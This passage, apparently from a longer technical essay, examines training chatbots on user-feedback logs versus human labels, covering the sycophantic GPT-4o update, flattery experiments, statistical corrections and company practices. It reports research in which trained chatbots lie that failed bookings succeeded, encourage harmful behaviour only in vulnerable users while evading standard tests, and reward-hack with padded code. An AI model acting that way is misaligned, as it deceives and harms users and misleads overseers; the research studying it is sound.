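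OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that memory made it worse in some cases. Some accounts blame the thumbs data alone, but OpenAI doesn't identify the primary reward signal or give results for a version trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, which it normally judges by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The company now calls this the wrong decision. Random assignment couldn't reveal the sycophancy because the experiment measured approval, and users did approve. Asking users to choose between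 answers didn't reveal it either, even though those choices are preference labels.

### How people rate flattering answers

Experiments on flattery suggest why users liked the update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

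Another 804 people read about someone else's conflict, in which most people had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. The flattering answer again received ratings 9% higher, but it reduced willingness to make amends by 28%. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour the flattering answer despite this effect.

People seem to choose flattery for reasons other than the usefulness of the advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

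However, more flattery doesn't always earn better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three with different sets of instructions and one left unchanged. They measured each version's accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version and rated it out of five.

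| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Result in the discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 |
| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

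Users gave lower ratings to the most accurate version but didn't reward extra sycophancy. Training on their ratings might therefore make a candid chatbot more agreeable without making an agreeable one much more sycophantic. The instructions changed both tone and agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its honesty. If so, a developer could improve the tone without making the chatbot less honest.

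The participants in all these experiments gave their opinions on request, so the results are evidence about user approval in general, not logs specifically. A developer who asked users for labels could have the same problem, but outside labellers have less reason to want reassurance about a quarrel they aren't part of.

### Simulated users who want approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users, because researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to manipulate real people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce more of the answers these simulated users rated highly and fewer of those they rated poorly. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. The simulated users gave lower ratings when it told them about the error,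 and it learned to claim that the booking had worked.

In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change.

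To prevent the behaviour, the researchers added conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, but this had little effect. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The simulation made manipulation easier than it might be in practice, because the background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent. In a variant without these descriptions, the chatbot still learned to target them, but it could use other clues. A chatbot trained on ordinary logs often can't infer what a user privately wants.

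Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a small Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of these approval-seekers from 0% to 50%. They then showed the model 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. An AI judge counted a reply as an endorsement if the model told the poster that they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

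Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the authors who were at fault and 61% of those who weren't. Each ten-point increase in the percentage of approval-seekers in training raised the endorsement rate for at-fault authors by three to four percentage points. Without any approval-seekers, that rate stayed at 34% to 36%.

The researchers checked whether the model had become worse at recognising fault or just more willing to endorse people. They measured how well it separated the two groups by

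d′ = z(share of not-at-fault authors endorsed) − z(share of at-fault authors endorsed)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The original shares of 61% and 34% give a d′ of about 0.69. Shares of 77% and 52% give the same value, although the model now endorses more people in both groups. Training had much this effect. The model separated the groups at least as well as before but applied a lower standard to everyone.

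An invented example shows how a minority can lower the standard for all. Suppose a quarter of users who are at fault want approval. They give an average reward of 0.9 if the chatbot endorses them and 0.3 if it criticises them. The other users give 0.6 and 0.7. A chatbot that can't tell them apart earns

endorse: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675

criticise: 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.600

Endorsing everyone earns the model more reward, even though three-quarters of users prefer criticism, because reactions give more weight to people who feel strongly. If each user had instead chosen between the two answers, every choice would have counted equally and criticism would have won by three to one.

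Asking for honesty hardly helped. Endorsement of at-fault authors rose by 11 percentage points when they asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the users' reactions with an AI judge, which rated each training conversation without being told what the user wanted. Raising the share of approval-seekers in training from zero to 50% still increased endorsement by 13 points, compared with 17 when the reward came from the users' emotions. The judge could read the users' replies and probably picked up their preferences from them.

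When the model could see what each user wanted during training, it behaved more like the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of the authors who sought approval, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Chatbots that remember their users may move closer to this case. Both studies used simulated users, so they show how the harm can arise but not how large it would be with real users.

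### Would labels have done better?

Supporters of logs can reply that chatbots also exploit reward models trained on deliberate labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces sycophancy to reward models that learn from human preferences to give agreement high scores. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on annotators' judgments learned to mislead the annotators about facts and code.

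Meta had a similar failure with its AI characters, whose main reward came from annotators' labels. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the A/B test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blamed overfitting to the reward model and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. They don't say whether that version's reward also included predicted user reactions.

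In the labels that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, however, the two answers were often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. The size of this preference also varied between datasets, so a developer may be able to reduce the problem through the choice of cases and annotators.

Williams and colleagues give a reason to expect users' feedback to be easier to exploit than annotators'. A chatbot normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so it can learn which tricks work on which kinds of users. This difference disappears if annotators hold the conversations themselves, as some do.

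The other reply, that a small weight on user reactions does little harm, is only partly supported. Meta's moderate version received 9.7% more hearts with a small loss of helpfulness, and Han and colleagues saw none of the repeated farewells that affected the more aggressive version. But goodbyes still nearly tripled, and follow-up questions fell by about half. The moderate weight limited the damage, but it was used alongside reward models trained on labels, so the result doesn't show that hearts would have been safe as the only reward.

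The choice of behaviour and training method also matters. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested different rewards for Ash, a mental-health chatbot, on simulated users by having a model pick the best of several replies. Picking replies for user agreement alone produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that a mixture of 26 signals produced. Rewards based on users' attitude to the chatbot also reduced signs of distress, but this may not have been an improvement, because users wrote shorter messages and apparently confided less.

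The mixture avoided this problem, and a chatbot trained on it brought more real users back in an A/B test. But when the researchers used the same mixture for online reinforcement learning, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a reward that is safe for choosing between replies can still be unsafe for training.

None of these studies compares logs and labels directly. All three of Meta's versions learned from labels, and two also learned from hearts. A fair test would train two chatbots from the same starting model, one with a reward model derived from logs and the other with a reward model trained on labels. It would compare them at several points where both had the same KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise, one chatbot might look worse only because its training had changed it more.

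Like a test of the reward models, this comparison would have to use outcomes that neither reward model had learned to predict, such as how often each chatbot sided with people who were at fault. If the log-trained chatbot did worse at every distance from the starting model, that would be strong evidence that logs are the worse source for training. If both chatbots deteriorated at the same rate, the problem would be optimizing too far for any learned score.

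## Statistical designs that join logs with labels or experiments

A developer can combine a large log with a small set of labels, using the labels to estimate how far the log is off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 logged answers and judges from what users did next that 70% of them were satisfying. The standard error is only about 0.15 percentage points. The company then picks 500 of these answers at random and asks the users whether the answers helped. The users say that 74 of the answers counted as satisfying didn't help, and that 14 of those counted as unsatisfying did. The log-based count for this sample is therefore too high by 60 answers, or 12 percentage points. With 100 million logged answers, the standard error would be below 0.005 points, but the estimate would still be about 70%.

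Subtracting the 12 points gives a corrected estimate of 58%. For a single answer, the log-based score minus the label is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 40 points. The correction therefore has a standard error of 40/√500, or 1.8 points. The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of 3.5 points, compared with about 4.3 points for the 500 labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name. If f is the log's verdict on an answer and Y is the label, then

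estimate = average of f over all N logged answers − average of (f − Y) over the n labelled answers

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula to estimate averages and call it the difference estimator. It works however inaccurate the judgments inferred from the log are, as long as the labelled answers come from the same population as the rest and nobody used their labels to tune those judgments. Corrections based on logs alone, such as that of Wang and colleagues, require an estimate of how often satisfied users stay silent, whereas this design uses the labels to measure the log's error directly.

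The saving in the example is modest. A company without the log would need about 750 labels for the same margin, so 100,000 logged answers replaced about 250 labels. If the log's verdicts had nothing to do with what users say, the margin would grow to 5.9 points, and the company would do better to ignore the log. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by adapting to the quality of the predictions. For an average, its formula is

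estimate = average label + λ × (average of f over the whole log − average of f over the labelled answers)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the log. In the example, the best value is about 0.7, which narrows the margin of error to 3.3 points. With the best λ and a very large log, n labels give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the log, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts from the log and the labels. In the example ρ is about 0.65, so 500 labels with the log are as precise as about 860 without it.

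Rare signals add much less. If 0.1% of answers receive a heart, and only satisfied users give hearts, ρ is about 0.03. Even an unlimited log of hearts would then help less than one extra label. A reward model trained on hearts might do better because it scores every answer. In either case, the correction only brings the log into line with the labels, so any bias towards flattery in the labels remains.

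### Correcting what a model learns

Training needs more than a corrected average. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the training loss. Their cheap labels come from an AI judge rather than a log. The corrected loss is

average loss with the cheap labels, over all N pairs − average of w × (loss with the cheap label − loss with the human label), over the n pairs that people judged

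The second part estimates how much the cheap labels distort the loss. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the weight w adjusts for the difference. It is the probability that the large set's model would write a given pair of answers, divided by the probability that the small set's model would.

In theory, the error from the small human sample grows with √(disagreement rate/n), where n is the number of human labels. If the cheap labels disagreed with people a quarter as often, the developer would need only a quarter as many human labels to keep this error the same.

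To test the method, Xia and colleagues started from correct labels, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a poor judge, and then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. In one task, a small model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. After training on the mixture of labels, it beat its starting version in 83.9% of comparisons. With the corrected loss, it won 93.3%, close to the 96.1% it reached when every label was correct.

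This was an easy test, because random mistakes do less harm than a shared bias, such as users' dislike of refusals. The two baselines were the uncorrected mixture and a full set of correct labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the noisy labels added to the correct 20%. To use the method on a log, a developer would also have to turn reactions to single answers into judgments about pairs.

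### Randomising a small share of traffic

Labels can correct errors in how logs measure the quality of the answers people saw, but they don't remove confounding in who saw which answer. A company can remove this confounding by randomising which answers it shows in a small share of its traffic and recording the probability of showing each one.

For example, the chatbot might give a brief answer with a probability of 80% and a careful one with a probability of 20%. In 1,000 such conversations, 320 of the 800 brief answers solve the user's problem, as do 120 of the 200 careful ones. The company wants to know how a version that gives the careful answer 70% of the time would do. It weights each outcome by the new probability divided by the old one, which is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for careful answers and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for brief ones:

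estimated success rate = (3.5 × 120 + 0.375 × 320)/1,000 = 54%

The company set the probabilities itself, so nobody has to model the users. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* uses weights based on such probabilities to learn which hidden instruction a system should give its language model for each user or situation.

The weights make the estimate noisier. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 390 here, so the 1,000 conversations are about as informative as 390 from a direct test of the new version.

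The method works best when the chatbot chooses among a few options. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested it on whole answers, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The study tried to estimate the quality of four setups from the logged answers of one Llama model. One setup was the same model with the same instructions, so its effective sample size should have been close to 100% of the log, but it was 26%, apparently because the recomputed token probabilities were unreliable. For the other three setups, it was below 1%.

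Smoothing the weights raised these figures above 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of setups correctly 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The logged model had seldom written the kinds of answers that the others typically wrote.

Landesberg and Narayan did much better when each setup wrote new answers. They had a cheap AI judge score every answer, then used a small sample of expensive scores to calibrate the cheap ones. The calibrated scores ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw cheap scores. Calibration made a bigger difference to the margins of error. The 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. GPT-5 supplied the expensive scores, so the test measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with users.

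Some logs don't contain the probabilities, so *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trains its model on old answers without exactly correcting for who wrote them.

### Training on randomly assigned texts

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, build the same weights into training. Their method, causal preference optimisation, needs texts that an experiment assigned to readers at random, with a numerical response Y from each reader. It trains the model to maximise

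value = average of [P_new(text)/P_shown(text)] × Y

P_new is the probability that the model being trained would write the text, and P_shown is the probability that the experiment would show it. The method doesn't need pairs, so it suits a log with one answer per prompt. But it assumes that every text the new model might write had some chance of appearing in the experiment. Lin and colleagues expect this assumption to cause little trouble if the model first learns to imitate the experimental texts, but results from Chatbot Arena suggest it could cause a lot of trouble for a general chatbot.

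A second version adds an outcome model g, which predicts readers' responses and can learn from a large confounded log:

value = average over the experimental texts of [P_new/P_shown] × (Y − g) + average over extra generated texts of [P_new/P_start] × g

P_start is the probability under the fixed model that generated the extra texts. The first part corrects the predictions, as in double machine learning. If the experiment's probabilities are right, errors in g cancel on average, no matter how confounded the log was.

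Lin and colleagues tested both versions with Llama 2 7B on two datasets. One contained social media comments that annotators had marked as hateful or not. The other contained short texts about the Hong Kong protests of 2019–20, whose readers had rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' continuations of 2,000 prompts from each dataset.

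On the hate-speech data, the version with an outcome model beat both a model trained on predicted responses alone and one trained only to imitate the texts. On the Hong Kong data, the simpler version did best. The responses there were hard to predict, so the outcome model may mostly have added noise.

The researchers then trained the outcome model on reversed Hong Kong responses, so that a 60 became −60. The model that relied on predictions alone became significantly worse, but the version that also used the experiment to correct for the misleading log improved. Lin and colleagues do not explain the improvement.

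The evidence has weaknesses. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only around 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method's guarantee also requires known probabilities, but the experiments used estimates from a language model because these worked better in practice.

### Learning the pattern of hidden confounding

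An experiment may cover only some users, such as those in one country. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, use a small experiment to learn how confounding distorts a large observational dataset, then apply the correction to everyone. For a person with recorded traits x,

true effect(x) = apparent effect in the log(x) + correction(x)

The method has three steps:

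1. Estimate the apparent effect from the log with any standard method.
2. For each person in the experiment, take Y/e if they received the treatment and −Y/(1 − e) if they didn't, where e is the known probability of treatment. Among people with the same traits, these values average out to the true effect.
3. Find the θ that minimises the sum of (value from step 2 − apparent effect − θ·x)², and use θ·x as the correction.

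The method assumes that the correction follows a simple pattern, here a linear function of the recorded traits, and that people with the same traits respond alike inside and outside the experiment. It doesn't require the log to record every confounder.

An invented example shows how the straight line can mislead. In a chatbot's log, careful answers appear to solve 10 percentage points more problems than brief ones, for new and long-term users alike. An experiment finds a true gain of 8 points for new users and 5 points for people who have used the chatbot for six months. The corrections to the log's estimate are therefore −2 and −5, and the line through them falls by half a point a month. Extended to users of two years, the line gives a correction of −14, which implies that careful answers solve 4 points fewer of their problems. But if the confounding stops growing after six months, the right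 correction is −5, and careful answers help these users by 5 points. The experiment included no two-year users, so it can't show which correction is right.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 4,218 pupils from Tennessee's class-size experiment. They created confounding by removing the better-scoring half of the pupils in small classes from the large dataset. The small experimental dataset contained only rural and inner-city pupils, while the large one also included suburban and other urban pupils. The two-step method predicted the effects of small classes more accurately than models trained on either dataset alone.

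The researchers had removed the better-scoring half of small-class pupils in every type of area, so a simple correction was more likely to work than it would be with most real logs. A chatbot's text is also much harder to summarise in a few traits than a pupil's school record.

### Predicting effects from past experiments

A company that has run many experiments can learn how its logs relate to their results. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, do this for advertising, where the same researchers had found that adjusting for differences between users often failed. They treat each finished experiment as one training example. Their model learns to predict

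effect per dollar = extra purchases or other actions caused by the campaign/cost of the campaign

The model can use facts known in advance, such as the budget and audience, and results logged afterwards. One such result is the last-click count, the number of purchases made within seven days of a click on the ad. Advertisers often treat this count as the ad's effect, although some of those purchases would have happened anyway. The table gives results from the April 2026 version of the paper, for 2,226 experiments at Meta. R² measures how well each method predicted the results of experiments left out of the model's training data.

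| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Last-click count taken at face value | 0.19 |
| PIE with facts known in advance | 0.35 |
| The same, plus average purchases in the audience | 0.46 |
| The same, plus the last-click count | 0.85 |
| All available information | 0.88 |

The last-click count overstated the true effect by a third on average, and by about 100% for travel companies. But campaigns with higher counts usually had larger effects, so the model could learn from experiments how much to discount the counts, which then became its most useful input.

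The improvement in decisions was smaller. Gordon and colleagues imagined an advertiser who judges a campaign a success if its effect per dollar exceeds some threshold. Judgments based on PIE differed from those based on the experiment for 8% to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12% to 20% for judgments based on the last-click count.

PIE needs many experiments. Its R² was 0.37 with 50, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. For a chatbot, each A/B test of a new version would be one training example, and Han and colleagues compared only ten versions. PIE would also predict only the effect of a whole version, so it couldn't rank two answers or score them for training. Like hearts, its inputs could become misleading if the developer trained the chatbot to raise them.

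### When the small sample no longer fits

All these designs rely on a small sample to represent cases outside it, but they fail in different ways when it doesn't.

| Design | What the company collects | What the design corrects | If the small sample is old or comes from other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | A log, plus labels for a random part of it | The log's average error, as judged by the labels | It subtracts the wrong error, and the margin doesn't show it |
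| Randomised traffic | Outcomes and the probability of each option | Confounding in who received what | The result holds only for the users and period tested |
| Experimental grounding | A log and a small experiment with the same traits and outcome | Confounding that follows a simple pattern | It can still work for other users if the pattern holds |
| PIE | Hundreds of experiments, with log summaries for each | Bias in the log summaries | Predictions get worse, sometimes severely |
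| Causal preference optimisation | Responses to randomly assigned texts, and perhaps a log | Errors in the predicted responses | The model learns to please the earlier readers |

If the company knows how the labelled answers differ from the full log, it can correct prediction-powered inference by reweighting the labels. Suppose 80% of the 500 labelled answers concern coding, where the log's estimate of satisfaction is 5 points too high, and 20% concern health, where it is 40 points too high. The average error among the labelled answers is 12 points, which gives an estimate of 58% satisfied users. If coding and health each make up half of the full log, the right correction is 22.5 points, and the true share is 47.5%. The company gets this result by giving each labelled coding answer a weight of 0.5/0.8 and each health answer a weight of 0.5/0.2.

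*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers such differences and points out that an uneven sample can be sensible. A company might label extra health answers because the log is least reliable there. But the company can't weight by something it didn't record, such as how patient its respondents were.

Which correction works better depends on whether the labeled sample resembles the full data. Landesberg and Narayan compared two corrections on 9,999 pairs of answers in which people preferred the first answer about half the time. The newer method uses a labeled sample to learn how the judge's scores relate to people's preferences. When people preferred the first answer in only 30% of that sample, the corrected estimate was 14 points too low. When they preferred it in 70%, the estimate was 14 points too high. The older formula, (q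 − ν)/(1 − μ − ν), stayed within a point of the truth because it uses the judge's two error rates, which can stay the same when one kind of case becomes more common. When the sample matched the full data, however, the older formula's typical error was 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the newer method.

Changes over time and new kinds of users can cause larger problems. PIE's R² was 0.87 for new campaigns by advertisers it had seen before and 0.72 for advertisers it hadn't. For 2020 campaigns, R² was 0.81 when it learned from other 2020 campaigns and 0.60 when it learned from 2019 campaigns. For small advertisers, R² fell from 0.86 to 0.30 when the training data included only larger ones. Gordon and colleagues therefore advise platforms to keep adding recent experiments and to run extra ones where they have few. AI companies replace their models often, so their samples may go out of date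 even faster.

Landesberg and Narayan propose collecting 50 to 200 new trusted labels for each new model, time period or group of users to check whether the old correction is still right on average. In their test, the correction passed for three setups and failed for a fourth, which they had instructed to give confusing, unhelpful answers. It overestimated the quality of those answers by 31 points out of 100. When the check fails, they advise learning a new correction or reporting no figure.

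A check of this size detects only large errors. With 200 labels and the 40-point standard deviation from the first example, the margin of error is 5.5 points. The check would easily detect an error of 31 points but would usually miss one of 3 or 4 points. Even an error that small could be larger than the difference between two versions the company is comparing. Errors in opposite directions on different subjects can also cancel out, so each subject needs its own set of labels.

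## How companies combine logs, labels and experiments

Companies rarely explain in detail how they train their chatbots. The fullest public accounts come from Meta and two makers of programming tools, GitHub and Cursor. OpenAI and Google have described parts of their training. None of these accounts describes a general chatbot trained on logs alone.

### One reward among several

Meta's experiment with hearts is the best-documented case of a log-derived reward used alongside rewards trained on labels. Han and colleagues knew that the model predicting hearts gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users seldom react well to being refused. Filtering such cases out of its training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped. They then left the cases in and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. Peng and colleagues instead corrected the refusals in WildReward's data directly.

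Meta's approach doesn't require anyone to find every misleading example in the log, but the labels protect only against the faults they cover. Neither label-trained reward was strong enough to stop the needless goodbyes. The safety reward scored only answers to hostile prompts, and the heart reward scored only answers to ordinary prompts from the product, so an unsafe answer to an ordinary prompt would have drawn no direct penalty.

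Rewards can also interact, so a company that adds a reward based on user reactions has to test the final combination of changes as well as each change separately. OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one update. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o release, each change had looked beneficial by itself.

With fixed weights like Meta's, a large enough gain in hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness. A developer could instead set a minimum level of helpfulness and use predicted reactions only to choose among the answers that reach it. The table compares the two rules on three answers with invented scores.

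| Answer | Helpfulness | Predicted reaction | Fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Minimum helpfulness of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | Passes |
| Thorough and friendly | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.69 | Passes and wins |
| Flattering | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.71, wins | Fails |

The minimum score keeps out the flattering answer, but it's hard to set. Bradley–Terry scores only compare answers to the same prompt, and Nie and colleagues found that answers in longer conversations received systematically lower scores. A single minimum would reject too many of those answers. Requiring each new answer to score at least as high as the current chatbot's answer to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

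Meta trains its AI characters with something close to a minimum score. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the best one only if its score is high enough. The chatbot then learns to imitate the kept answers, a method called rejection sampling. Nie and colleagues tried five user signals and kept two, the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a reply within ten minutes, which serve only as extra scores for ranking the candidate answers. The published procedure applies the minimum to one overall score, so it isn't clearly a test of helpfulness alone. Picking from a few answers gives the chatbot less room to exploit a faulty signal than reinforcement learning does.

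### Choosing what to label

A log can be useful even if it doesn't measure quality, because it contains the questions people really ask. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta picks conversations for its annotators. The system first filters out private and unsafe material, then drops prompts that closely resemble others. It also ensures that opening exchanges make up at least 10% of the sample and that no single character supplies more than 3%. Annotators compare answers, flag needless refusals and repetitive phrasing, and rewrite poor answers.

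To find difficult prompts, the team first chose those whose answers had low average scores, but this produced four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, which tend to be long. It now looks for prompts on which the scores of several answers differ widely.

Fresh cases matter because reward models go out of date quickly. A Meta reward model trained on labels up to 23 September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in that batch, but only 57.2% in the batch of 18 October. A new reward model also trained on the October labels reached 72.1%. In an A/B test, Meta compared a chatbot trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic with one trained on prompts from older versions' traffic. The newer prompts raised use per active user by 10.6%.

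Meta also had three annotators judge each pair in a sample to test where repeated labels are worth paying for. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs. Repeated labels mattered more for testing. Training on single labels raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% on unanimous pairs, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% when the test used one label per pair. A company could therefore train on single labels and collect repeated labels only for testing.

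In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes safety tests based on difficult production conversations, chosen because existing models didn't yet handle them ideally. It introduced these tests after models had begun to score near the top of its older ones. LinkedIn similarly uses reports from users to decide which posts its human reviewers see first. The LinkedIn example comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven online platforms.

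If a log flags a good answer by mistake, the company wastes a label but doesn't train on a false verdict. The greater danger is that it overlooks failures that no one complained about. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult cases don't represent average traffic, and an invented example shows how far off they can be. Suppose users complain in 2% of conversations. Annotators check 900 of these and 100 of the others, and find faulty answers in 60% and 10%. The error rate in the sample is 55%. Weighted by how common each kind of conversation is, the rate is

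0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 10% = 11%

About nine in ten of the faulty answers come from conversations without a complaint, but only a tenth of the labels cover those conversations. With so few labels, the margin of error is about six percentage points. A company that uses complaints to choose which conversations to label should therefore also label a good number picked at random.

### Checking a new version before release

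Han and colleagues propose rejecting any new version that lowers the predicted rate of hearts. They would use this check only alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the heart score mainly reflects a positive tone.

For its AI characters, Meta checks such predictions with A/B tests that last seven days and typically give each version 10% of the traffic. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased use. The reward model showed an unusually strong preference for the unsuccessful twelfth version on prompts from real users, but preferred it only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning of overfitting.

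GitHub describes a similar process for its next edit suggestions, a feature of the Copilot programming assistant that proposes changes as a programmer works. Training relies on editing sessions recorded with volunteers' consent and on a large AI model that grades the suggestions. GitHub first tried training on the finished changes that programmers submit for review. These didn't show the intermediate steps or the moments when it was best to suggest nothing, and the resulting model did worse than an ordinary language model.

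GitHub looks at users' behaviour last, in A/B tests that measure how often programmers accept or hide suggestions. Over one summer it tested nearly thirty candidate models, and none was good enough to replace the existing one. The table shows the changes for the three updates it did release. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept.

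| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

In May and November the acceptance rate rose because the model made fewer unwanted suggestions. Programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, or slightly fewer. That could still be an improvement, since they had complained of too many interruptions, but someone looking only at the acceptance rate would think they were getting more help.

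A/B tests remove confounding between versions, but a short test can favour the wrong one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook stopped using some of its measures of content quality in one group's feeds. The largest effect came from removing the measures against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. A seven-day test would probably have led both companies to the wrong decision.

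Since withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results are good. It also plans to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Volunteers may spot faults that the usual measures miss, but they probably differ from the average user.

### Training on accepted code

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing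 a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether more might follow elsewhere in the code.

This design avoids two of the main problems with chatbot logs. Users accept or reject almost every suggestion, so Cursor doesn't have to guess what a lack of response means. The data also come from the model's own random choices, and Cursor trains only on reactions to the current version. Deploying a new version and collecting the next batch of data takes one and a half to two hours.

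The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. By the same calculation as for GitHub, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so most of the benefit again came from interrupting programmers less.

The remaining weakness is that programmers may accept code that doesn't help them much. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally trained Copilot's code completion to maximise its acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Its newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The change of goal didn't end reward hacking. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long suggestions padded with comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty.

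Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to complete whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the improvement.

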